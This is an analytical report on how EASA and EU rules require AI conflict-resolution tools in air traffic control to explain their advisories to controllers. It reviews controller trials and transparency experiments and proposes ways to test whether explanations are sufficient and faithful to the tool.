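At Level 2 the human remains accountable for the operation, even when the tool makes the decision. Controllers could therefore have to answer for clearances they never approved, which is a strong reason to show them what the tool is doing while they can still stop it.

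The controller must also be able to oversee the tool effectively. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. In NASA's simulation, one screen showed nearly 50 aircraft. A controller who can override any clearance but cannot follow most of them formally has Level 2 authority, but in practice that authority is closer to Level 3.

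### What counts as an explanation, and for whom

The concept paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an AI application produces its results. An explanation is that information. Under this definition, a tool must be able to explain its clearances but does not necessarily have to display a reason with each one.

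The five items that controllers in TAPAS wanted on the screen did not cover "how an AI application produces its results". A strict reader of that phrase could conclude that a display of those items contains no explanation.

However, EASA also says that explanations should help people who use a system at work to trust it, anticipate its behaviour and understand its actions. An explanation such as "Turn B left, which gives 11 NM and no new conflict" helps users understand an action without describing the model. Approval could depend on which reading the authority prefers, so developers would benefit from settling the question before they design the display.

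EASA separates the controller's explanation from those it expects for other people. For a single left turn by B, the four groups would need quite different things:

- The controller needs to know that B is the slower aircraft and will pass safely behind A.
- The developer needs to know which inputs lead the model to choose left turns across many conflicts, and in which kinds of traffic it performs badly.
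- The certification authority needs evidence that the developer has found the model's limits, errors and biases.
- The accident investigator needs a record of the data and calculations behind this particular turn.

The last three groups want a detailed account of how the system works internally. EASA covers their needs under AI assurance and the controller's explanation under human factors. A developer therefore cannot satisfy both requirements with one display. The TAPAS heat map of neighbouring flights would suit an engineer looking for faults better than a controller resolving a conflict.

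EASA also expects the system to record data to monitor its safety in service and support investigations. This data would help fill the kind of gap in the records that investigators faced after Überlingen.

### One conflict with ten minutes left and with two

The five qualities in EASA's definition can be applied to aircraft A and B, although EASA itself does not apply them to a conflict tool. Suppose the tool detects the conflict ten minutes before the predicted loss of separation. If B turns left 10 degrees at once, it passes behind A at a distance of 6.4 NM.

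With two minutes left, the usual left turn has become dangerous. If the radio call and the pilot's response take 18 seconds, a 20-degree left turn leaves less than 1 NM between the aircraft, compared with 2.9 NM if nobody acts. B is now so close to the crossing that it has to turn right and pass ahead of A. A 20-degree right turn after the same delay leaves 6.5 NM.

| Quality | Ten minutes left | Two minutes left |
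|---|---|---|
| Understandable | "Turn B left 10°, passes 6.4 NM from A" | "Turn B right 20° now, 6.5 NM", in the usual place and format |
| Reliable | The distance and reason match the tool's calculation, and the display shows the age of the wind data | The same, plus an automatic check against all nearby traffic |
| Relevant | Why B and not A should turn, what the wind could change, and when B can resume its route | Why B should not make the usual left turn |
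| Level of detail | One main reason, with rejected alternatives on request | A few words |
| Timing | While the 10-degree turn is still enough | Together with the advisory |

In the ten-minute case, the 10-degree turn has to begin within about 94 seconds to preserve 5 NM. If the radio call and the pilot's response take 18 seconds, the controller has about 76 seconds to read and decide before the tool must propose a larger turn. "Appropriate timing" should therefore depend on how long the advisory remains valid as well as on how far away the conflict is.

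Uncertainty also matters more at ten minutes. If B flies 15 knots faster than forecast, the 10-degree turn leaves only 4.9 NM of separation. Over two minutes, the same error moves B by half a nautical mile, so a warning about the wind would take time to read and add little.

The two-minute case shows why a shorter explanation can still include a reason. A controller who normally sends the slower aircraft behind the faster one might see "turn B right" and assume that the tool has made a mistake. A short note such as "left turn: under 1 NM" could prevent a dangerous correction. An experienced controller might see the danger immediately from the radar picture and not need the note. Either display, with or without the note, could therefore reasonably count as having an appropriate level of detail.

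### What an authority can check

Some of the guidance is clear enough for an authority to check. The authority can establish whether the tool or the controller carries out an action, and test whether the controller can override the tool at any time.

EASA also limits how critical the AI software may be. In air traffic management, software assurance levels run from 1, the most demanding, to 4. For now, EASA will accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only if the AI component contains no software at levels 1 or 2. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only if all the software in the component is at level 4. Good explanations would not exempt a conflict-resolution tool from these limits.

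A tester can also partly check warnings about untested conditions. The developer has to define the conditions in which the system and its AI component are meant to work. These might include a maximum number of aircraft and a limit on the age of the wind data. The tester can then feed the tool wind data older than the limit and see whether it warns the controller.

But the warning's usefulness depends on where the boundary is set. A boundary that is too narrow could produce so many warnings that controllers ignore them, while one that is too wide might let the tool continue in traffic nobody has tested it on. The tool also cannot monitor a condition that is missing from its data.

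The authority can measure how "reliable" an explanation is, but EASA's definition sets no minimum. In TAPAS, for example, the decision tree that explained the flow-management tool did not always match the original model. The definition leaves open how many mismatches are acceptable and whether they may include the most dangerous cases.

"Relevant" and "appropriate" leave the most to the developer's judgment. This latitude is reasonable because the same guidance has to work for pilots, mechanics, flow managers and controllers, and a fixed reading time would not suit them all. But one developer could offer ARTIMATION's bare solution and another its storyboard, and each could call its choice appropriate for the same controller. The word barely limits the choice until the developer writes down the task, the time available and what the controller should be able to decide.

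In its 2026 paper, EASA proposes that the evidence for a system should increase with the safety risk and with how heavily people rely on it. This principle could narrow the choice. Controllers rely most on the tool when time is short, so the principle favours stronger testing of late advisories before the tool enters service.

EASA accepts in the concept paper that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box", and that developers may then have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. An automatic check against nearby traffic would be one way. The TAPAS researchers took a similar view, but EASA keeps explainability in its framework and treats such measures as an addition to it.

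### Where the MAHALO and ARTIMATION guidelines differ

Cocchioni and colleagues published their guidelines from the two projects in 2023, before this issue of the concept paper appeared. The MAHALO guidelines say that transparency is not required as long as the system does the right thing, which directly conflicts with EASA's description of explainability as "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess".

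The conflict becomes smaller if what a tool can explain is separated from what it shows. A personalised tool could show only "turn B left" when the controller would normally do this, and add a reason when its proposal departs from that habit. This would follow the guidelines' advice to explain departures from the controller's preferences. Under EASA's text, though, the tool would still have to be able to explain the familiar turn, however closely it resembled the controller, because a familiar turn can be wrong.

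The texts agree more closely about time. The guidelines recommend transparency for tasks without tight time limits, but treat the resulting separation as enough explanation for urgent conflicts. EASA's "appropriate timing" could allow for this. The two-minute example suggests an exception when the correct solution is the opposite of what the controller would normally do.

EASA's concept paper lists building the user's trust as one purpose of explanation, while the MAHALO researchers wanted explanations to make users less likely to accept a poor tool. By 2026 EASA described both over-trust and under-trust as problems, which fits the MAHALO argument better.

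Neither text resolves how AI assurance would work for a tool personalised to each controller. EASA counts configuration control, meaning control over which version of a system is in use, as part of that assurance. A personalised tool could exist in dozens of versions, and evidence that one controller understands its proposals might be of little use in judging whether a colleague who takes over the sector with another version does too.

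### Where the European rules stand

EASA began to turn its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), one aim is to support systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable".

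The consultation was due to close in February 2026. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* names the US Federal Aviation Administration, Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing among the members of the group that helped develop the proposal. This partial list consists of a regulator and companies that mostly build or supply technology and training. Comments from working controllers would be especially valuable on the word "appropriate", since they know how much they can read while other aircraft wait for instructions.

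The first proposal is a general framework for every part of aviation, and it prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that a second proposal would connect this framework to existing aviation rules. EASA planned the second proposal for 2026.

EASA's terms of reference for the work list the regulations on controller licensing, air traffic management services and ground equipment. Changes to these regulations could affect what a display must show, how a control centre uses the tool and what its controllers are taught about it.

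The paper that EASA presented in September 2026 does not list the second proposal among the agency's recent work. It still calls NPA 2025-07 a proposal and describes no changes made in response to comments. The requirement to explain a conflict advisory was therefore still in rulemaking ten months after the first consultation opened.

Some of the tools tested with controllers also fall outside the 2024 guidance, which covers supervised learning and begins to cover unsupervised learning. EASA left reinforcement learning, the method behind the TAPAS conflict tool, for a later issue. ARTIMATION's genetic algorithm and the hand-written rules of Project Bluebird's Hawk are not machine learning. These omissions matter because EASA expects AI to be used for conflict resolution. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection and resolution among the practical uses of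 AI in air traffic management.

EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 to fill these gaps, and comments closed on 12 August 2026. The draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from rules and stored knowledge. It also explores Level 3, the highest level, at which the human may supervise from elsewhere or be absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). The first set of proposed rules does not include Level 3.

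Level 3 would raise the question of who should receive a conflict tool's explanation, which does not arise at the lower levels. If nobody is supervising the sector, showing the explanation on its screen does not improve safety. The explanation would have to go to a remote supervisor in time for them to act, or to engineers and investigators afterwards.

### How far the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has its own requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it.

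These articles probably do not bind a conflict tool directly, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic but not in air traffic. However, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that EU institutions must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. A controller's entitlement to an explanation would therefore come from aviation rules. Because those rules must only take the Act's requirements into account, they can adapt its wording to a job in which decisions may take seconds.

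The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, amended both the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation. A developer should therefore check the amended texts rather than rely on the link between the two laws as it stood in 2024.

The Omnibus also postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date from which a conflict tool must explain its advisories depends on when the amended aviation rules take effect, not on either of these dates alone. The second EASA proposal is a step towards those rules.

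A narrower definition of "safety component" could also affect which tools the Act covers. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience do not qualify.

A tool sold to prevent losses of separation seems clearly to have a safety function, even if it only advises. This is less clear for CORA, the part of the JARVIS assistant that ranks resolutions by what controllers are likely to prefer. Its provider could describe the ranking as user assistance, although a hurried controller might take the first option. Existing aviation safety rules would still apply to such a tool, but the link to the AI Act's transparency requirements would be weaker.

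The Act's provision on AI literacy also covers systems that are not high-risk. As amended, it requires organisations that provide or use AI to support their staff in learning about it, which probably includes a control centre that introduces a conflict tool. This requirement could affect controllers more directly than anything else in the Act. It concerns training, which is where participants in both TAPAS and ARTIMATION thought detailed explanations belonged.

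## How to test whether an explanation is sufficient

EASA leaves it to developers to propose an appropriate level of detail, so they need a way to show that a display gives controllers enough explanation. They could ask controllers whether it does, or test whether controllers understand the display. They could also count how often controllers accept the tool's advisories, check whether they accept the right ones and refuse the wrong ones, or measure whether they can take over in time. A display can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

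### Five criteria

| Criterion | How to measure it | How a display can pass and still fail the next criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers say it is enough | Questionnaires and interviews | They are content with "Turn B left 20°", but cannot answer when asked at what point B should turn back |
| They understand it | Questions about what the tool will do next, and why | They can explain the turn correctly, but refuse it because they would rather turn A |
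| They accept the advice | Share of advisories accepted | They accept nearly everything, including a turn that takes B too close to a third aircraft |
| They rely on it appropriately | Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advisories | They refuse that turn, but need 90 seconds to find another solution when only 60 remain |
| They can take over in time | Time to a safe clearance, and the separation that results | – |

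The MAHALO researchers argued that a good explanation of a poor proposal should lower acceptance. A refusal therefore does not always count against a display, and the third criterion means little without the fourth. At level 3 the controller has nothing to accept, so the fourth criterion becomes whether the controller stops the clearances that need stopping and leaves the others alone.

The TAPAS team relied mainly on the first criterion. The ARTIMATION and MAHALO teams also asked participants to rate their own understanding, and the MAHALO team recorded acceptance. A self-rating is closer to the first criterion than the second, because people can feel they understand a display they have misread.

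The published accounts of these three trials describe no deliberately unsafe advisory that needed a controller's approval. The researchers may have included some without reporting them, but no published result shows how often controllers refused one. Where the researchers concluded that a display was sufficient, they meant that controllers were satisfied with it, felt they understood it or acted on it, not that it helped anyone stop a bad clearance.

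Researchers often measure trust as well, but it is a poor substitute for watching what people do. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports only a modest correlation between people's trust in an automated aid and whether they followed its advice. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that trust may not predict how well people detect an aid's failures.

### The price of catching a wrong advisory

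Suppose a tool issues 1,000 advisories, of which 50 are wrong. With a brief display, controllers accept 98 per cent of the right advisories and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. With a fuller display, they accept 92 per cent of the right ones and 25 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Brief display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advisories accepted | 931 | 874 |
| Right advisories refused | 19 | 76 |
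| Wrong advisories accepted | 30 | 12.5 |
| Wrong advisories refused | 20 | 37.5 |

The fuller display prevents 17.5 wrong acceptances but causes 57 needless refusals. It is therefore the better display if a wrong acceptance is more than about 3.3 times (57 / 17.5) as harmful as a needless refusal.

When wrong advisories are rare, the overall share of correct decisions is almost useless as a measure of whether controllers check them. In this case, a controller who accepted every advisory without looking would be correct 95 per cent of the time. Controllers make the correct decision in 95.1 per cent of cases with the brief display and 91.2 per cent with the fuller one. They also accept 96 per cent of all advisories with the brief display and 89 per cent with the fuller one, so both of these simpler scores would favour the brief display.

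The harm from each kind of error is hard to quantify. A needless refusal makes the controller find another solution. If that takes half a minute, the 57 needless refusals over the 1,000 advisories take about half an hour in total. A wrong acceptance can lead to a loss of separation, although the controller or a short-term alert may still catch the error. In quiet traffic, most people would probably put the ratio of the second harm to the first far above 3.3. In heavy traffic the ratio is lower, because the half-minute takes time from other flights that may need it.

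The threshold also depends on how often the tool is wrong. In this example it is

(0.06 / 0.35) × (number of right advisories / number of wrong advisories)

where 0.06 is the drop in acceptance of right advisories and 0.35 the drop for wrong ones. With 5 wrong advisories in 1,000 instead of 50, the threshold rises from 3.3 to 34. As a tool improves, a display that makes controllers more critical causes more needless refusals for each mistake it catches. This calculation assumes that controllers keep refusing the same share of wrong advisories when they rarely meet one, which is doubtful.

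Some of the improvement may also come from wariness. Controllers who grow suspicious of every advisory will refuse more wrong ones without getting better at telling them from right ones. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, can separate the two effects. In its simplest version, controllers with the brief display who became wary enough to accept only 92 per cent of the right advisories would accept about 35 per cent of the wrong ones. Wariness alone would therefore explain 25 of the 35 percentage points by which wrong acceptances fell. The other 10 points come from better judgement. A developer might achieve the 25-point reduction with a warning in training.

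### Experiments with wrong advice

Most experiments that deliberately include wrong advice come from outside air traffic control. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 students and members of the public to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, after an automated aid recommended one. Both versions of the display showed the aid's scores for each vehicle. The fuller version also showed which hazards, such as thunderstorms, the aid had taken into account and how much each had changed the score. Participants also had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate, so the researchers tested their understanding instead of asking about it.

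With the fuller display, participants found the aid easier to use, reported less workload and made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds, compared with 18 seconds with the simpler display. When the recommendation was right, they accepted it and correctly judged the information behind it 94 per cent of the time with the fuller display and 88 per cent with the simpler one.

The fuller display met the first three criteria but did not help participants refuse wrong recommendations from an aid whose information was accurate in 90 per cent of missions. They refused 65 per cent of these recommendations with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the simpler one. When the aid was accurate in only 65 per cent of missions, participants with the fuller display refused 76 per cent of the wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked the more reliable aid less closely. A conflict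 tool would need to be far more reliable than either aid before a control centre could use it, and that reliability might make its rare mistakes even harder to catch.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar experiment with 131 students, in which a more transparent display again made people faster and more accurate. The researchers also told half of the participants whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When the stated confidence was lower, they refused more wrong advice but also more right advice, so the label brought no overall gain. This is the wariness effect again, and a conflict tool that only marked an advisory as uncertain might have the same result. The paper also cites three earlier experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with an aid.

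The evidence from air traffic control is thinner and mixed. In *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (2019), the amount of transparency did not significantly affect acceptance, workload or frustration. The group with the more explicit display received more short-term collision alerts. Both groups could preview an advisory and compare it with their own solution, but neither made full use of this.

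Two other experiments were more encouraging. *Ecological Interface Design* (2016) reports a display feature that helped people detect sensor failures, especially in complex traffic. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) gave novices and professional controllers an imperfect conflict-resolution tool and a vertical situation display. Both groups performed better and were more aware of the traffic, whether it was light or heavy. The experiment also shows that researchers can test professional controllers with a tool that makes mistakes.

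### What the reviews of transparency add

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, about half of them military. They examined workload, performance and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. They found that transparency had the clearest benefits when people responded to proposals, as controllers do at levels 1 and 2. Four of these experiments measured how often people accepted right proposals and refused wrong ones, and three found that people did both more often with a more transparent display. None found any change in workload.

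Five experiments asked people to supervise automation and intervene when necessary, which is closer to level 3. Most, but not all, of the results also favoured transparency. In one experiment, people guided a robot round a track. When the robot also explained what its moves were meant to achieve, their workload rose, but their situation awareness and performance did not improve. In another, licensed nuclear operators supervised a program as it started up a whole plant. Operators given two extra screens showing the program's activities detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of the plant's information than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the program, and that the separate screens drew their attention away. The TAPAS controllers did not want to look away from the radar picture, and doing so may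 have worsened their monitoring as well as being inconvenient.

In the other six experiments, people only monitored the automation. The effects were unclear, and hardly any of these experiments measured performance, since the participants had nothing else to do. These experiments therefore offer little guidance on level 4, where the controller may not be involved until the tool prompts them to step in.

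Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. In a stricter review, Rajabiyazdi statistically combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The two reviews are compatible, because several experiments can each find a benefit while the average effect remains uncertain.

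Most later work with experts comes from shipping. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an automatic collision-avoidance system. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload. Their task resembles a controller's, although navigators usually have more time to read the information.

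The mixed results may partly reflect differences between people. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), a more transparent display improved accuracy only among participants with better attentional control, the ability to direct and hold attention. Controllers may have more of this ability than most students, so experiments with students may underestimate the benefit. But a display could also pass a test based only on the group average without helping some of the controllers who have to use it.

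The timing of an explanation may matter too. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, instructions that described simple features of the aid's algorithm substantially improved performance, whereas a confidence rating on each case did not. This supports the view of the TAPAS and ARTIMATION participants that explanation belongs largely in training. A fair comparison of displays should therefore come after proper training.

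### What a clean record can prove

In the TAPAS malfunction runs, controllers noticed the fault every time. Valle and colleagues do not give the number of runs, so suppose there were ten and that they were independent of each other. If controllers really miss a share p of such faults, the chance that they miss none in ten runs is

(1 − p)¹⁰

If the true miss rate is 26 per cent, the chance of a perfect record in ten runs is still about 5 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence, such a record is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26 per cent. More runs without a miss lower this limit, but slowly.

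| Independent runs without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Runs by the same controller are not fully independent. A controller who has caught one fault will look for the next, and one with a poor scanning habit may miss several. If five controllers did two runs each, and each controller's second run had the same result as the first, the ten runs would count as only five, and the limit would be 45 per cent.

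The calculation also applies only to the kinds of fault in the test, so runs with an obvious fault prove nothing about subtler ones.

### Whether the explanation is true of the tool

An explanation can meet all five criteria in a trial and still be false. Suppose the tool displays "Turn B left, because flight D blocks a right turn". D is where the display shows it, the controllers find the reason convincing, and the turn works. But the model may recommend a left turn for the slower aircraft at nearly every right-angle crossing, whatever is on its right. The false reason does no harm until a crossing where a left turn is dangerous. Controllers who believe that the tool compared both sides will then be less likely to check its recommendation.

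Some statements on a display describe only the traffic, such as "This turn gives 11 NM of separation and no new conflict." A separate program can check such a statement without knowing how the tool chose the turn. Most of what the TAPAS controllers wanted to see was of this kind. An explanation of why the tool chose the turn must also accurately reflect how the tool chose it, which is harder to verify.

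Testing whether an explanation is sufficient is easiest when the tool follows written rules. AWARE, a SESAR project, is developing an AI assistant that gathers the same picture of the traffic as the controller. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's conflict tool, which does not use AI. The tool works out possible manoeuvres for both aircraft and tests each one against the surrounding traffic, assuming it starts at once, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. It then ranks the safe ones by fixed criteria, such as whether the controller will have to give a second clearance. For each manoeuvre, it stores answers to questions such as whether the manoeuvre is free of conflicts, why not if it isn't, and whether the controller has to coordinate with another sector.

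In one example from altered Swiss traffic, an aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet while another was descending to the same level. They were due to pass 1.5 NM apart in two minutes. The tool recommended sending the cruising aircraft direct to a later waypoint. It had rejected a 1,000-foot climb because a third aircraft was at 38,000 feet. An assessor can rerun each step, so the explanation is a record of what the tool did.

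That record still does not guarantee a good advisory. The tool gets its data through the assistant's AI-based modules, so an explanation could accurately describe how the tool reached its advisory and still rest on an error from those modules. The predicted flight paths can also be wrong. Nine controllers who discussed the tool after tests in Malmö said predictions often fail to match what aircraft do, particularly because of wind.

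A true explanation may still be insufficient. In the Swiss example, the recommended short cut requires coordination with the next sector, according to the record, and the controller has two minutes to arrange it. The Malmö controllers wanted reasons as early as possible, while they still had time to assess them. But the evidence consists of interviews, so AWARE has so far tested its explanations only against the first criterion.

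### Copies and importance scores

Developers cannot read a neural network's rules directly, but they can train a simpler model to imitate it, as the TAPAS team did for flow management. Their copy usually matched the original, but a high average match rate can hide disagreement in the cases that matter most. In the earlier example, a copy that agreed with the tool on all 950 right advisories and none of the 50 wrong ones would still match it in 95 per cent of cases.

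If the copy would have turned aircraft B right and the tool turns it left, the system can withhold the copy's reason and tell the controller that no reason is available. Agreement does not establish that the copy's reason is also the tool's, because two models can choose the same turn for different reasons.

Another approach is to measure how much each piece of input matters to the network. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, tried this on a very simple problem. A single simulated aircraft had to cross a square of 40 by 40 NM without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the learned agent could turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or keep its heading. The network gave each of the three actions a score, and the agent took the one with the highest score. To explain a choice, the researchers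 calculated

importance of an input = |∂Q / ∂(input)|

where Q is the score of the best action. The result says how much that score would change if the input changed slightly. A bar chart, which they call a saliency map, compared the aircraft's position and heading, its distance from the target and the position of the no-fly zone. The bars for the zone were tallest when the aircraft was passing it, and the bar for the target dominated towards the end. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as an agent that attends first to safety and then to its goal.

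The bars do not establish this interpretation, because they measure how much each input affects the best score, whereas the agent's choice depends on the gap between the scores. Suppose the agent scores a left turn at 50 and keeping the present heading at 48. A small change in one input raises both scores by 10, so that input gets a tall bar even though the agent would still turn left. A change in another input raises the left turn's score by 1 and the present heading's by 4. That input gets a short bar, although the change would reverse the decision.

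The no-fly zone is also a problem because, as Mehmeti and colleagues describe the experiment, it was always in the same place. The network therefore had no chance to learn what the zone's position means, and it could have learned a curved path that happens to work on this one map. The tall bars for the zone might then reflect little more than the values the network started training with.

The researchers present the work as a first step. No controllers took part, and the aircraft had no other traffic to avoid. The researchers also mention other methods, such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a particular decision. Those estimates need checking against the tool in the same way.

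### How to catch a plausible but false explanation

The tester has to change the facts an explanation relies on and check whether the tool responds as the explanation implies. Asking experts whether the explanation sounds right is not enough, because a false one may also sound sensible. In the no-fly-zone experiment, the tester would move the zone 10 NM to one side and run the agent again. If the aircraft still flew its old curve, the agent had not been avoiding the zone.

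A tester can check a conflict tool's explanation by editing a copy of recorded traffic and rerunning the tool. If the display gives aircraft A as the reason for turning B, the tester can raise A by 1,000 feet. The tool should no longer turn B. The tester can then put A back and remove an aircraft that the explanation does not mention. If B's turn changes, the explanation left out an aircraft that affected the decision.

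If two other aircraft are each reason enough to turn aircraft B, removing only one of them from the scenario won't change the tool's advice. The tester should remove both before concluding that neither mattered.

A developer can also build in a deliberate fault, such as making a test version of the tool ignore all traffic above 38,000 feet. If the tool then proposes a climb into the path of an aircraft at 39,000 feet and explains that the level is free, a controller may be able to spot the mistake, because the explanation includes the false assumption behind the proposal. An explanation that mentioned only fuel savings would leave the fault hidden. A cruder check is to scramble the network's learned values. If the explanation looks just as convincing afterwards, it cannot have depended on what the network had learned.

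None of this requires controllers, so a developer can run it on thousands of recorded conflicts. The developer should report the results for wrong advisories separately, since a false reason is most likely to do harm when the advisory is wrong.

### A test protocol

Once the explanations have passed these checks, a trial can test whether they help controllers. It would compare two displays across different automation levels, lead times and traffic conditions, with both correct and incorrect advice.

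| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Automation level | Level 2 (approval); level 3 (supervision) |
| Lead time | 7 minutes; 2 minutes |
| Traffic | Moderate; heavy |
| Advice | Right in 95 per cent of cases; wrong in 5 per cent |
| Display | The action and its effect; the same with one short reason |

Automation level, lead time, traffic and display give 16 combinations. If 20 controllers each handle 80 advisories, every combination gets 100 advisories, 5 of them wrong. At one advisory every three minutes, this takes each controller four hours, plus training. Each display is then tested with 40 wrong advisories. By a standard calculation, about 30 independent wrong advisories per display give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 25 per cent. Detecting a fall from 40 to 25 per cent with the same chance would take about 150.

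So a trial of this size could show which display is better overall, but could not reliably show whether the better display differs between seven minutes and two minutes. A team that cares most about that question should drop another factor, such as traffic, or recruit more controllers. Making a third of the advisories wrong would save time, but Gegoff and colleagues' results suggest that controllers would then check more carefully than they would at work.

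Some of the wrong advisories should be visibly wrong on the radar, such as a turn towards a third aircraft. Others should depend on something the radar does not show, such as old wind data, because a display might help with one kind of error and not the other. The wrong advisories should also come at unpredictable times, after a long run of good ones.

Controllers need ordinary work to do during the trial, with pilots to answer and other flights to move, because an explanation that helps with one conflict may cause them to miss another. The researchers should record:

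- whether the controller accepted, changed, refused or stopped each clearance;
- how long this took, and whether the advisory was still valid by then;
- the separation that resulted, and any other conflict the controller missed;
- how long the controller went on watching the two aircraft afterwards.

The last item matters because controllers can accept a resolution that adds to their work. The Malmö controllers gave the example of a crossing at 7 NM, which is technically safe but goes against local practice, so they would feel obliged to keep watching it.

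To measure situation awareness, the researchers can stop the simulation and ask controllers where aircraft B is going and which aircraft the tool controls. The answers are better evidence than controllers' ratings of their own awareness. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, a test of participants' knowledge showed a benefit that their self-ratings did not show.

The team should agree on the pass criteria with controllers and the authority before the trial starts. These would include the relative weight given to a wrong acceptance and a needless refusal, and the longest acceptable time to issue a safe clearance at each lead time. Otherwise the team could easily choose, after the trial, whichever criteria its preferred display happened to meet.

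Takeover needs a separate test, in which the tool fails without warning at level 3. Even if all 20 controllers coped with one failure each, the miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. A control centre could collect more evidence through its regular simulator training. If 300 controllers each met one unannounced failure a year and none missed it, the centre could estimate the miss rate for that kind of failure at below 1 per cent. The rate in live traffic might be higher, because controllers expect trouble in a simulator.
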